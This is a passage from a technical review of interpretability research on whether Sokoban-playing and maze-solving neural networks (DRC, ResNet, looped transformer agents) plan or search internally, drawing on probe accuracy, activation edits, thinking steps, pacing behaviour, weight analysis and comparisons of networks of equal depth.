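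Random vectors test whether any disturbance of a given size would send the agent the long way. For the ResNet, the random vectors must also be multiplied by four for this test to work. Even then, the test does not show that the edit changes a plan. Neither the agent nor a box can enter a wall, so the correct label for every wall square is "never". A probe trained on an early layer may therefore learn a "never" vector that mostly means "wall". Adding that vector to the short path would make the network treat the path as blocked, and a competent agent would take the long way whether or not it plans. A random vector is unlikely to resemble a wall, so the test would not rule out this explanation.

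The method that Taufeeque and colleagues used on the DRC is less open to this objection. It edits the activations h as follows:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h·p) p / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's vector for the desired direction. The edit raises the probe's score for that direction to a chosen level α, and the researchers also set the scores of the other answers to zero. They apply the edit where a box stands and check whether the box moves in the new direction, so the test does not require the agent to avoid a square. The DRC's success rate on this test was 49.3% for box directions on hard levels. The rate was 82.5% when the researchers counted a case as successful if any alternative direction worked without causing an obvious deadlock. Applying the same test to a ResNet, block by block, would reveal more about whether the network uses its plan than the results published so far.

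### Planning within one pass or competent play

One explanation of the ResNet results is that the network plans across its layers instead of over time. Each block would extend or correct the previous block's plan, and the last blocks would turn it into a move. Probe accuracy rises over the layers, as this explanation predicts.

Some of that rise occurs because later layers receive information from more of the board. In the ResNet of Taufeeque and colleagues, information from the whole board reaches every square by about the third or fourth block, and single-layer probe scores also stop improving at about the fourth, so this wider access could explain most of the rise without planning. In the ResNet of Bush and colleagues, every square can depend on the whole board after four blocks, again assuming 3 by 3 convolutions, yet the probes keep improving until the 10th and 16th. Wider access can't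 explain this later improvement, which is therefore better evidence of a computation that takes many steps.

Two studies from 2026 make planning across layers more plausible. Anokhin and colleagues compared how much of the plan they could decode from a shallower and a deeper Sokoban agent, both with memory. They could decode less from the shallower agent at the start, but it caught up over the next few moves. This suggests that extra layers and extra moves can substitute for each other. *Looped Actor*, by Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, introduces an agent that is closer to a ResNet. It is a transformer that chooses each move from the current board alone, applying the same block repeatedly until its probabilities for the next move stop changing. With each repetition, the pushes of an optimal solution became easier to predict from its activations. On levels it solved, it also used more repetitions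 when more pushes remained.

An agent can build up a solution within a single move without remembering anything from the previous move. This doesn't show that an ordinary ResNet does so, because the looped agent reuses one set of weights, while a ResNet would have to learn similar operations separately in each block. Predicting an optimal solution is also a different test from predicting what the agent itself will do.

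The other explanation is that future moves are easy to decode from any agent that plays well, whether or not it plans. These agents may represent their future moves because they are also trained to estimate their future reward, which depends on how many boxes they will place and how soon. In the DRC, Taufeeque and colleagues found that linear probes on activations averaged over the board could recover at least 95% of the variance in this estimate. They think the probes work by indirectly counting the squares that the agent will step on. A ResNet could likewise represent its future route to estimate its reward, and choose its moves in some other way.

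However, probes don't always decode a competent agent's future moves well. When Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts that chase the agent, they found little sign that it represented the direction from which it would next enter each square. They had some success only when they looked no more than 16 steps ahead. The ghosts make the distant future less certain, so this agent may have had less reason to represent it.

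The interventions are the main evidence that the ResNet uses its plan to choose moves. If the decoded moves served only the reward estimate, editing them should not have changed the agent's route. The objection about walls weakens this evidence, especially at the first block, where the edits worked best. The objection applies less to the second half of the edit, which adds a direction instead of "never".

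The ResNet probably represents a plan, meaning a sequence of future actions, and there is some evidence that it uses one. The evidence that it also searches, by comparing several plans and choosing the best, is limited to a handful of decoded examples.

If the ResNet plans, it can't serve as a non-planning comparison for the DRC. If it doesn't, then a non-planner can reach an F1 score of 84.5% for future box moves, and the DRC's 86.4% is hardly evidence of planning, because planners and non-planners would be almost equally likely to produce such a high score. The argument that the DRC plans therefore has to rely on the interventions, the improvement of the plan with extra ticks, and the analysis of the weights.

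### An agent labelled as non-planning

Another Sokoban study, *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024), classified a feedforward agent as non-planning before examining its activations. The study compared three types of agent. Explicitly planning agents, represented by MuZero and Thinker, use a learned model of the game to simulate what might happen. Implicitly planning agents, represented by DRC(3,3), have no such model but behave as if they plan, for instance by improving with extra computation. Non-planning agents have no model and show no planning-like behaviour. The feedforward agent, called IMPALA after a training algorithm, represented this type.

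Chung and colleagues say they classify agents by training algorithm. But IMPALA, the algorithm behind their non-planning agent, can also train a DRC, and both Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues used it to do so. The non-planning agent differed in its network, a kind of ResNet from which Chung and colleagues had removed the recurrent layer. Without memory, it could not have shown the benefit from thinking steps that helped the DRC qualify as a planning agent.

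The task was to predict an agent's next five actions, with credit only if all five were right. The predictor always received the current board and action. In one condition, it also received the agent's inner state. This was the simulated futures for the explicit planners, the hidden states at every tick for the DRC, and the output of the last residual block for IMPALA.

The predictor was a three-layer transformer, far more powerful than a linear probe and able to work out likely moves on its own. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a powerful decoder can build a coherent plan that the activations do not contain if it predicts actions one at a time and receives its earlier guesses as input. Chung and colleagues avoided this by predicting all five actions together. They also measured how well the same predictor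 did without the inner state, which is a stronger baseline than a linear probe given only one square.

Access to the most visited simulated future raised prediction accuracy from 40% to 87% for MuZero, with a similar gain for Thinker. Access to the inner state gave a moderate gain for both the DRC and IMPALA, but it did not help predict whether either agent would step on a randomly chosen square within five moves.

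Chung and colleagues had expected the DRC's activations to be more informative than IMPALA's, because a non-planning agent's activations would contain no plans. The similar pattern for the two agents gives little support to that distinction. The activations may contain plans, or they may simply describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from; Chung and colleagues left both explanations open. The second is quite possible, because the predictor had at most 50,000 steps of play to learn from, while the agents had trained on 25 million. Chung and Krueger were later among the researchers who reported preliminary evidence of planning in the 24-block ResNet.

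Their other reason for the label was that non-planning agents usually do badly in games that require planning. In Sokoban, whether such agents do badly depends on how long they have trained. Guez and colleagues' ResNet was still weak after 20 million steps, close to the amount of training in this study, but became a strong player with more training.

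## Agents with fewer computation steps per move

A feedforward agent differs from the DRC in its whole design. Researchers can make a closer comparison by keeping the recurrent design and changing only how many steps the agent computes before each move. If the DRC builds its plan step by step, the plan should improve as the number of steps increases.

### Built-in ticks and added thinking steps

The number of internal ticks is part of an agent's design. DRC(3,3) makes three passes before every move throughout its training, and its weights adapt to that. Thinking steps come after training, when researchers hold the agent still at the start of a level. Each thinking step includes all of the agent's ticks, so after k thinking steps a DRC(D,N) agent has applied

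(k + 1) × D × N

ConvLSTM layers in sequence before its first real move. For DRC(3,3), that is 9 layers without thinking steps and 99 with ten.

Ticks and thinking steps both add computation, but experiments on them support different conclusions. Agents with different numbers of ticks are separately trained networks, so they may also differ in skill. An experiment with thinking steps compares a trained network with itself, so differences in parameters, memory or training cannot explain the result. Planning and serial depth could each explain it, and the experiment alone does not distinguish between them.

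Guez and colleagues gave five trained DRC networks up to ten forced steps at the start of each level and tested them all on the same 5,000 medium levels. This test produced the gain of about 5% mentioned earlier. A flat LSTM, which also has memory, did not improve when given extra steps, so memory and time are not sufficient for a gain. However, this LSTM had only one layer and one tick, and flat LSTMs play Sokoban badly. It may have failed to improve because it could not solve most medium levels with any amount of time.

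Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gain of 4.7 percentage points with six thinking steps, and a slight decline beyond 16. On levels that the agent solved only with the six thinking steps, the agent without them pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions.

Bush and colleagues varied the length of the solution directly. They built 80 levels like the corridor levels described earlier, in which an early push onto the nearest target blocks the way to another box, and made versions with corridors of length 2, 6, 10 and 14. The agent solved at least half of the levels at length 2 without any thinking steps. To solve at least half, it needed one thinking step at length 6, two at length 10 and three at length 14.

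This pattern would be expected if a plan grows along the corridor and has to reach the entrance before the agent commits itself, but also if the agent is marking reachable squares, the alternative raised earlier.

### Four ways to divide the computation

Before each move, DRC(3,3) runs three ConvLSTM layers three times, DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once, and DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times, so all three perform nine layer computations. DRC(1,1) performs only one.

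| Agent | Layers | Ticks per move | Serial depth per move | Parameters relative to DRC(3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | 1 | 9 | about 1.7 |
| DRC(1,9) | 1 | 9 | 9 | about 0.8 |
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 0.8 |

The ratios come from the sizes of the agents that Taufeeque and colleagues rebuilt. DRC(3,3) has 1,285,125 parameters and DRC(1,1) has 987,525. The difference comes from two extra ConvLSTM layers, so each layer has 148,800 parameters. Repeating a layer adds no parameters, so DRC(1,9) is the same size as DRC(1,1). DRC(9,1) has three times as many parameters in its recurrent layers as DRC(3,3).

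On unfiltered levels, Guez and colleagues found that DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended up with a similar score, while DRC(1,9) did worse. When they trained the two stronger designs directly on medium levels for a billion steps, DRC(9,1) solved 94% of medium test levels and DRC(3,3) solved 91.5%. An agent with enough layers can therefore play well without repeated ticks.

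DRC(9,1) still repeats its computation, however. Its state carries over between moves, and it applies the same nine layers again at every move. An agent with one tick per move can therefore refine a plan step by step, though only by one step per move, so it is a poor example of a network that lacks this ability.

In a preliminary study, Bush and colleagues examined DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) after 100 million training steps. With five thinking steps, DRC(9,1) solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels and DRC(1,9) an additional 0.8%. The five steps add 45 layers of computation to either agent, but DRC(1,9) runs 45 more ticks and DRC(9,1) only five. If the number of ticks determined the gain from planning, DRC(1,9) should have gained more.

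But DRC(9,1) was also the stronger agent, solving 94.2% of unseen levels compared with 84.9% for DRC(1,9). A weaker agent could gain more from thinking steps because it has more levels left to solve, or less because it may be unable to solve many of them with any number of steps. Bush and colleagues do not give the agents' scores on medium levels without thinking steps, which would help to show which effect is larger. The small gain may also be partly due to chance. If they used 1,000 medium levels, as in their other tests, 0.8% is a net change of eight levels.

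DRC(9,1) also has more than twice as many parameters as DRC(1,9), and its layers can specialize, while DRC(1,9) has to plan with one set of weights. Probes found DRC(9,1)'s plan for the boxes mainly in layers 6 to 8 and its plan for its own path in layers 8 and 9. Edits to a box's route worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the box plan but only layer 6 changes it.

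Comparing DRC(1,9) with DRC(1,1), which has the same parameters and a ninth of the computation, would better isolate the effect of ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found that DRC(1,1) gains clearly from thinking steps, much as DRC(3,3) does. DRC(1,9) gained almost nothing from them. The comparison is loose, since the DRC(1,1) had trained for 2 billion steps, 20 times as long as the DRC(1,9), and its gain was measured at the best number of thinking steps instead of a fixed five. Still, it doesn't support the idea that an agent's ability to use extra time comes from built-in ticks.

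DRC(1,9) may gain little from extra ticks because its nine passes per move already nearly complete its plan. Its decoded plans became more accurate over the 45 extra ticks, so they had not fully settled, but the number of levels it solved barely changed. Accuracy here measures how well the decoded plan matches the agent's later moves, and a better match does not guarantee better moves.

### Generalization in DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1)

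DRC(1,1) looks like a natural comparison for DRC(3,3) because it does much less computation before each move. Guez and colleagues trained both agents on small sets of levels and tested them on new ones. With 10,000 training levels, the generalization gap (the share of training levels solved minus the share of test levels solved) was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for DRC(1,1).

The agents trained on levels with four boxes. On levels with seven, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%.

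The larger network generalized better, even though it might be expected to memorize more of its training levels. The same happened when Guez and colleagues trained both networks to imitate an expert player. The two made similar numbers of errors on small training sets, but DRC(3,3) did better on the test levels. Guez and colleagues took these results as a sign that the larger agent had learned a general procedure for solving levels.

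A general procedure need not be planning, though, and DRC(3,3) has both more layers and more ticks than DRC(1,1). According to Guez and colleagues, it has about 300,000 more parameters and uses three times the computation. DRC(1,1) applies only one layer per move, which may be too little to compute a rule that works on all levels. It would then have to rely on cues that happen to work on the levels it has seen, which would produce a large generalization gap whether or not DRC(3,3) plans.

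There is also good reason to doubt that DRC(1,1) is a non-planner. A probe can read its future box moves fairly well. Taufeeque and colleagues found that these decoded plans become longer and more accurate during thinking steps, and that extra time makes the agent less likely to rush its first boxes, as with DRC(3,3). Its plans are less reliable further ahead. The generalization gaps are therefore probably between an agent that plans well and one that plans less well. They do not measure how an agent without plans would perform.

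### Pacing

An agent that can waste moves can gain extra time without researchers giving it any. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their DRC(3,3) sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. They proposed that the agent does this to gain time for planning, and called the behaviour pacing.

A cycle here is a sequence of steps that begins and ends in the same board state. Merging overlapping cycles left 13,702 from medium levels. Most began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least developed and a bad push can do the most damage.

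The decoded plans were also worse than usual when a cycle began. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues matched each step in a cycle with a step outside any cycle at the same point in another episode.

| Measure | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the plan at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 score per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

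The plan improved about 60% faster during cycles. Some of this difference could arise even if the cycles had no purpose, because a poor plan has more room to improve. The researchers matched steps by time, not by plan quality, so the comparison does not rule this out.

Their interventions are more convincing. When they forced the agent to take six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappeared. In another experiment, when the agent was about to begin a cycle of N steps, they gave it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it would have made after the cycle. Half of the unfiltered training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer. In these cases the agent evidently needed only the time to think, not the walking.

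Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained DRC(3,3) for 800 million steps with an extra action that does nothing. The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, and the penalty for idling was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 points in different runs. The agents idled more often when the penalty for it was smaller, while the total number of steps in cycles, counting the idle ones, stayed roughly constant. If cycles were only navigation errors, there would be little reason for idle steps to replace them. Some cycles remained, and they accept that a minority are accidental.

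Waiting reduces the agent's total reward, which may explain why it does not always pace. In training, waiting six steps loses 0.6 points. It also reduces the value of all later rewards by about 17%, because a reward counts for 3% less with each step of delay. The agent already solves more than 99% of unfiltered levels, on which it trained, so waiting on every level would lose more than it gained. An agent that maximizes reward should wait only where a level looks difficult, and it will sometimes misjudge the difficulty.

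An agent that isn't given thinking steps may still gain time to compute by walking in circles. This pacing complicates any comparison with the same agent given thinking steps. If the agent paces, the measured planning effect is only the benefit of forced thinking steps beyond the time it already gains by pacing, so it understates the total benefit of extra computation. The measured effect could even shrink as an agent gets better at deciding when to wait.

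DRC(1,1) also paces. Thinking steps removed more than 60% of its early cycles, a smaller share than for DRC(3,3), so a larger share of its cycles may be accidental. No one has reported how often DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) pace. If one paces more than the other, that could explain part of the difference in their gains. Bush and colleagues' agents could also stand still and lost only 0.01 points per step, so they could wait more easily than the agents in which Taufeeque and colleagues studied pacing.

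A stricter control would let the agent walk in its circle, then reset its memory to what it was before the circle. The agent would spend the time but keep none of the computation. If pacing serves to improve the plan, the agent should then solve fewer levels or start another circle.

### Whether extra time only makes the network deeper

A sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that the agent plans. On this view, thinking steps let a recurrent network imitate a deeper feedforward one. The network extracts more complex features from the current board and uses them to choose a better move, without needing to represent what it will do later.

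This is partly true by construction, because a recurrent network that runs for more steps computes the same thing as a deeper network whose layers share weights. The disagreement is about what the additional layers compute.

The decoded plans improve during thinking steps, which is some evidence that the agents compute plans. In DRC(3,3), the probes predicted future moves more accurately over five thinking steps (15 ticks). Taufeeque and colleagues also measured the decoded plan's length by adding up the unbroken chains of predicted pushes that start at boxes, and found that these chains grew. A general improvement in features would not obviously produce longer connected routes.

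But the probes could become more accurate for another reason. They predict what the agent will eventually do, and as the time to move approaches, its activations become more similar to those that will produce its moves. Better features of any kind could also make future moves easier to predict. DRC(1,9)'s plans improved with hardly any benefit to its play, which is another reason not to rely on probe accuracy alone.

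The weight analysis in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives a better answer. In *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of the paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) sorted the 96 channels of DRC(3,3) by what they represent. A channel is one of the 32 maps of the board that each layer keeps in its state. The researchers identified 59 of the channels as path channels, which represent the future paths of boxes, the agent, or both. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

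Some path channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later ones. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the second move stays in a long-term channel until the first is over. It then passes to a short-term channel, where the network can act on it. The network therefore represents the order of future moves as well as their location.

The weights between these channels extend the paths and resolve conflicts between them. The encoder marks the first short path segments near boxes, targets and the agent. On each pass, one group of weights extends a segment by one square in the same direction, and a second group extends it around a corner. The second group is weaker, so a path turns mainly when it cannot continue straight. Walls, boxes and targets produce negative values at nearby squares, which stop the path from growing past them.

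Repeating these operations lengthens paths and removes conflicts between them, which explains why extra passes help. This is a deep computation on the current board, as the objection says, but the features it produces are sequences of future moves, and the network acts on them. When the researchers edited the box-movement channels, the agent's next action changed as intended in 86.3% of cases.

The researchers also removed much of the accumulated computation from some channels, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. At each step, they replaced the memory in those channels with what the network would have computed from the previous observation alone, starting from an empty memory. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, they also tested 37 of them chosen at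 random, which still reduced the share by 41.3%.

This is close to an ideal comparison here because the weights and training stay the same and only the length of computation behind certain activations changes. It indicates that the DRC benefits from earlier computation mainly through the paths it has built. But the edited network runs in conditions that were absent from its training, which could account for some of the loss.

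Results on large zigzag levels fit the same account. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final layers with small probes so that it could play on boards of any size. It then solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones no matter how many thinking steps it had, presumably because paths faded before they reached their goal. In the later work, they made the weights that carry activations between layers and between ticks 20% stronger, and the network solved levels up to 25 by 25.

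None of this shows that planning requires recurrence. A deep feedforward network that extended paths across its layers would also be planning, so the objection gives no reason to treat such networks as non-planners.

### The dispute over search

An agent can build paths without searching, and researchers disagree about whether the DRC searches. Bush and colleagues say the DRC's procedure closely resembles a parallel form of bidirectional search, which works forward from the starting point and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. They base this on decoded plans that grow from boxes and from targets, often for several boxes at once, and that change when a route turns out to be impossible.

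Bush and colleagues also changed levels while the agent was playing. When a new wall blocked the route the agent had planned for a box, the decoded plan shifted to another route over the next few steps. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the plan changed in some levels but not in others. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones. That would be compatible with search, since many search procedures stop at the first solution that works, but also with a procedure that only repairs broken paths.

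Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded in 2024 that the DRC does not search. They found no separate values for different plans and no sign that the network represented several plans at once. Some of their own results count against this conclusion. When they forced a bad plan on the agent and then stopped intervening, it usually formed and followed a better one.

The analysis of the weights overturned part of the 2024 conclusion. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both appear in the path channels after the first passes, and then only one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active, so the network settles on one because the routes suppress each other.

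*Interpreting learned search* calls the strength of these activations analogous to a value function, an estimate of how good each option is, and presents the DRC as an actual example of a mesa-optimizer. The title of the published version refers to planning instead of "learned search".

The analogy partly holds, since the negative values that weaken a blocked path do reflect a predicted failure. But a path's strength does not measure its length, even though the agent loses points for every step. The network tends to pick short routes because they are usually the first to connect a box to a target. Picking the first route to connect often gives the same result as comparing outcomes, without estimating them.

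The network also handles each box separately and has no single representation of the future board, so the race between routes does not explain how it avoids moves that are good for one box but bad for another. With enough thinking steps, the agent avoids such a move in the corridor levels, so it must take the blocked corridor into account. The missing part of the explanation may lie in the 21 of 96 channels that the researchers could not interpret, some of which seem to matter more on difficult levels.

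## Recurrent and feedforward maze solvers of equal depth

Sokoban agents of different designs usually differ in serial depth, memory or both. Supervised puzzle solvers can be matched more closely because each network receives a whole problem and outputs a whole answer, so it has no earlier moves to remember. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) paired recurrent networks with feedforward networks of the same serial depth and tested both on problems harder than their training problems.

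### Pairs with and without shared weights

Both networks in a pair start with one convolution, continue with a series of residual blocks of four convolutions each, and end with three more convolutions. The feedforward network has separate weights in every block, while the recurrent network applies a single block k times. The serial depth of the recurrent network is therefore

depth = 1 + 4k + 3,

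and ten iterations match a 44-layer feedforward network. During training, the two differ only in whether the blocks share weights. After training, researchers can increase k in the recurrent network, but the feedforward network has no more blocks to apply.

The pairs learned three tasks.

- **Prefix sums:** for each position in a string of bits, the network outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Training strings had 32 bits.
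- **Mazes:** the network marks the shortest path in an image of a maze, and every pixel must be right. It trained on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 squares, each square two pixels wide.
- **Chess puzzles:** the network marks the squares that the best move starts and ends on. It trained on 600,000 puzzles with difficulty ratings below 1,385.

Both kinds of network solved over 99% of prefix sums and over 97% of mazes when tested on new problems as difficult as those in training. But in chess, the recurrent networks solved 92% of the easy puzzles, while the feedforward networks solved 84%.

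The table compares them on harder problems at equal depth.

| Test problems | Layers | Recurrent | Feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-bit strings | 40 | 25.0% | 22.2% |
| 40-bit strings | 48 | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| 13×13 mazes | 20 | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| 13×13 mazes | 44 | 29.7% | 22.5% |

Sharing weights helped at every depth, but most of the improvement came from extra iterations. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and more than 70% when run for five more. On longer bit strings, extra iterations raised accuracy above 90%. Gains in chess were modest.

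Adding layers did not have the same effect on feedforward networks. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained some with 132, 264 and 528 layers. The best results were 53% of 40-bit strings solved and 27% of 44-bit strings, and the deepest network achieved neither.

When trained directly on the harder problems, however, feedforward networks solved over 97% of mazes and over 99% of prefix sums. They evidently have the capacity for these problems but lack a way to carry over what they learned on small ones. This failure to generalize doesn't show that they solve small mazes without planning.

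### Recall and progressive loss

When the recurrent networks of 2021 ran for too long, their answers got worse again. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022), by several of the same researchers, describes two changes made to address this.

The first change, recall, feeds the original problem into the network again at every iteration. If r is the repeated block, φ_k its output after k iterations and x the problem, then

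without recall: φ_k = r(φ_{k−1})

with recall: φ_k = r([φ_{k−1}, x])

where the square brackets join the two inputs. Without recall, a detail of the maze that the features lose is gone for good.

The second change, progressive loss, trains the network to improve an answer from any starting point. At each training step:

1. The network runs for a random number of iterations, n, which do not affect the weight update.
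2. It continues for k more iterations, with n + k at most 30, and training adjusts the weights to improve the resulting answer.
3. A separate run of 30 iterations supplies the ordinary loss, and training minimizes (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × progressive loss. The best value of α for mazes was 0.01.

Because the starting point varies, the network cannot learn a step that works only at, say, the fifth iteration.

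All the maze networks were trained on 9×9 mazes and solved over 99% of new mazes of that size. The table shows each network's best accuracy on larger mazes, at any number of iterations.

| Network | 13×13 | 59×59 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 38.2% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 85.6% | 0% |
| Recurrent, progressive loss | 86.1% | 0% |
| Recurrent, recall | 99.9% | 82.7% |
| Recurrent, recall and progressive loss | 99.9% | 97.3% |

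The final version also solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201×201 squares, and 20 of its 26 failures had a single wrong pixel.

The plain recurrent network, the closest match for the feedforward one, also solved none of the 59×59 mazes, so recurrence alone was not enough. The networks that succeeded also had recall, which gives the network the maze again at every iteration. The feedforward network lacked this, and a fairer comparison would feed the maze into each of its blocks. Recall also proved essential in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026), where a recurrent network without it immediately stopped changing its answer and solved nothing.

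### What equal depth leaves unequal

The two networks have equal depth only when the recurrent one runs for the number of iterations used in training. On 59×59 mazes, the best networks needed nearly 1,000 iterations. They use recall, which adds a fifth layer to each iteration, so they ran almost 5,000 layers, compared with 124 in the feedforward network. A 3×3 convolution moves information by one pixel, so a 124-layer network cannot trace a corridor much longer than 124 pixels, or 62 squares, one step at a time. Some of the feedforward network's failures on large mazes may reflect this limit. Even on 13×13 mazes, the recurrent network without recall did best with 40 iterations, or 164 layers.

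The networks also differ in parameter count. Based on the layer sizes, the plain recurrent maze network has about 0.63 million parameters and the feedforward network about 17.7 million, or 28 times as many. The feedforward network clearly has enough parameters, but it may have too many for this purpose, since each block can learn something that works only on small mazes. Matching parameter counts instead leaves the depths unequal. The feedforward maze solver in *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) has slightly more parameters than the paper's recurrent model, but nothing equivalent to that model's 75 internal ticks.

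The two kinds of network were also trained differently in the 2022 maze experiments, with the feedforward networks using a tenth of the recurrent networks' learning rate and four times as many passes through the data.

Comparing the cleaner 2021 pairs at equal depth isolates the effect of sharing weights, which forces a network to build its answer by repeating one operation. Running the recurrent networks for more iterations then shows the effect of further repetition. Neither effect requires planning, since prefix sums show the same pattern as mazes and keeping a running total involves no plan. The pattern also appears in image recognition. In *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025), a recurrent network with 24 iterations recognized corrupted pictures better than a feedforward network of equivalent depth.

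Gains from extra iterations are even weaker evidence when the training objective rewards such gains, as progressive loss does. The Sokoban agents' gains from thinking steps are more informative in this respect because nobody trained the agents to use them.

### A maze solved without comparing routes

In the post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety organization, describes retraining the maze network of Bansal and colleagues and plotting its output over 40 iterations on a 33×33 maze. In the plots, the operation the network repeats looked like dead-end filling, a standard method that repeatedly blocks squares with only one exit.

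In the small maze below, # is a wall, S is the start and G is the goal. Each number gives the round in which dead-end filling blocks that square.

```
S . . . . . G
# # 4 # 4 # #
1 2 3 # 3 2 1
# # # # 1 # #
```

In every round, the method blocks each open square that has exactly one open neighbour, except S and G. The first round blocks the three tips of the side branches. This leaves the squares marked 2 with one open neighbour each, so the second round blocks them. The junction on the right, marked 3, stays open until both branches beyond it are blocked. After the fourth round, only the path from S to G is open.

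If we treat the open squares as the method's current answer, the number of wrong squares falls each round, from 9 to 6, 4, 2 and then 0. Mazes with longer side branches need more rounds. A network that worked this way would benefit from extra iterations and could solve mazes far larger than those it trained on.

The method works because a maze without loops has only one route between any two squares, so the squares left unblocked must be the solution. An agent could use the result as a plan, but the method produces it without search, since it never compares routes or traces one from the start.

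Suppose we remove the wall between the two squares marked 3. The side branches then join into a loop, giving two routes from S to G. Dead-end filling blocks the same squares as before in the first two rounds and then stops, because every remaining square apart from S and G has at least two exits. Both routes stay open. To choose the shorter one, the method would need information about their lengths.

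The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze, but describes it as too limited to reveal much about more capable mesa-optimizers.

### Loops and starting points

The original training and test mazes had no loops, and the start was always a dead end. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) changed both conditions in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. They first confirmed that the recall network trained by Bansal and colleagues could solve larger mazes. With 3,000 iterations, it solved all 100 test mazes at each size up to 99×99.

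Adding loops to the mazes sharply reduced accuracy, and running the network beyond 30 iterations did not help. The network left the loops in its output, as dead-end filling would. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output matched dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including cases where dead-end filling gave the wrong answer.

The network does not follow dead-end filling exactly. When Knutson and colleagues let the start have several exits, accuracy on 9×9 mazes without loops fell from 100% to 72%, and it was lower for mazes with more exits from the start. Dead-end filling would have solved these mazes. The network had apparently learned something that depends on the start having one exit, as it did in every training maze.

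The researchers also trained new networks on 9×9 mazes that included some loops. Even a small amount of looping in the training mazes greatly improved overall accuracy, but the new networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and the researchers could not identify what method the networks used. The original network's impressive extrapolation may therefore have depended on training mazes that a simple local rule could solve.

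Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) show in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* that a very small model can solve such mazes. Their model has 18 learned weights and updates each square using only the squares around it. It solved all 1,000 loop-free 30×30 test mazes by filling dead ends, but none of the 1,000 mazes with loops. After they added a layer whose values shrink with distance from the goal, bringing the total to 29 parameters, the model solved 999 of the mazes with loops.

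The added layer supplies the missing information about length. The model now uses an estimate of how near each square is to the goal, which brings it closer to search, but it still does not generate complete routes and compare them. Mazes with loops are therefore a better test for search than larger mazes without loops, although a model can solve them without searching.

### Newer pairs of equal depth

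In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained networks to follow a chain of links. The input lists the links of a 16-node cycle in random order, and the network must report the node a given number of steps from a starting node. The looped network repeats a block of four layers eight times and has 3.2 million parameters. The non-looped network has 32 separate layers and 25.7 million parameters.

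The result depended heavily on the learning rate. At 0.001, all five looped networks learned the task and none of the five ordinary ones did. At 0.0003, all five looped networks and four of the ordinary ones learned it. At 0.0001, only one of each did. Testing a single learning rate could therefore have suggested either that ordinary networks fail completely or that the two types barely differ. On a 32-node cycle, where the chains are longer, one of three looped networks learned to follow six links, and no ordinary network learned to follow more than one.

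These networks trained on every chain length in the test, so the experiment measures how easily they learn, whereas the maze experiments measured extrapolation. The advantage can reverse in language modelling. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that ordinary transformers predicted text better than looped ones given the same amount of computation.

Sesodia and colleagues also used probes to find where each intermediate node appeared. In the looped network, the nodes became decodable one after another over successive iterations. When they copied in activations from a run with a different starting node, the network usually finished that other walk, so it was using the intermediate results.

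In the feedforward networks that learned the task, probes could decode the intermediate nodes only near the last layers. In one example with four links, all the intermediate nodes became decodable between layers 26 and 30. The probes read only the position just before the answer, so earlier layers may have held partial results at other positions. Still, a feedforward network of equal depth can evidently represent the intermediate steps of a long computation.

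## Early training checkpoints as non-planners

The equal-depth pairs still differed in whether their layers shared weights. A network and an earlier checkpoint of itself do not differ even in that. They have the same layers, parameter count, serial depth and memory, and only the values of the weights have changed. Most terms of the equation given at the start drop out, leaving

S(late) − S(early) = planning + training + skill

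If the early checkpoint does not plan, it is a closer match to the later one than any feedforward agent is. But the network learns many things between the two checkpoints besides any ability to plan.

### Fifty checkpoints of one agent

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint of their DRC(3,3) every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. They wanted to know whether plan representations appear at the same time as the benefit from extra thinking time.

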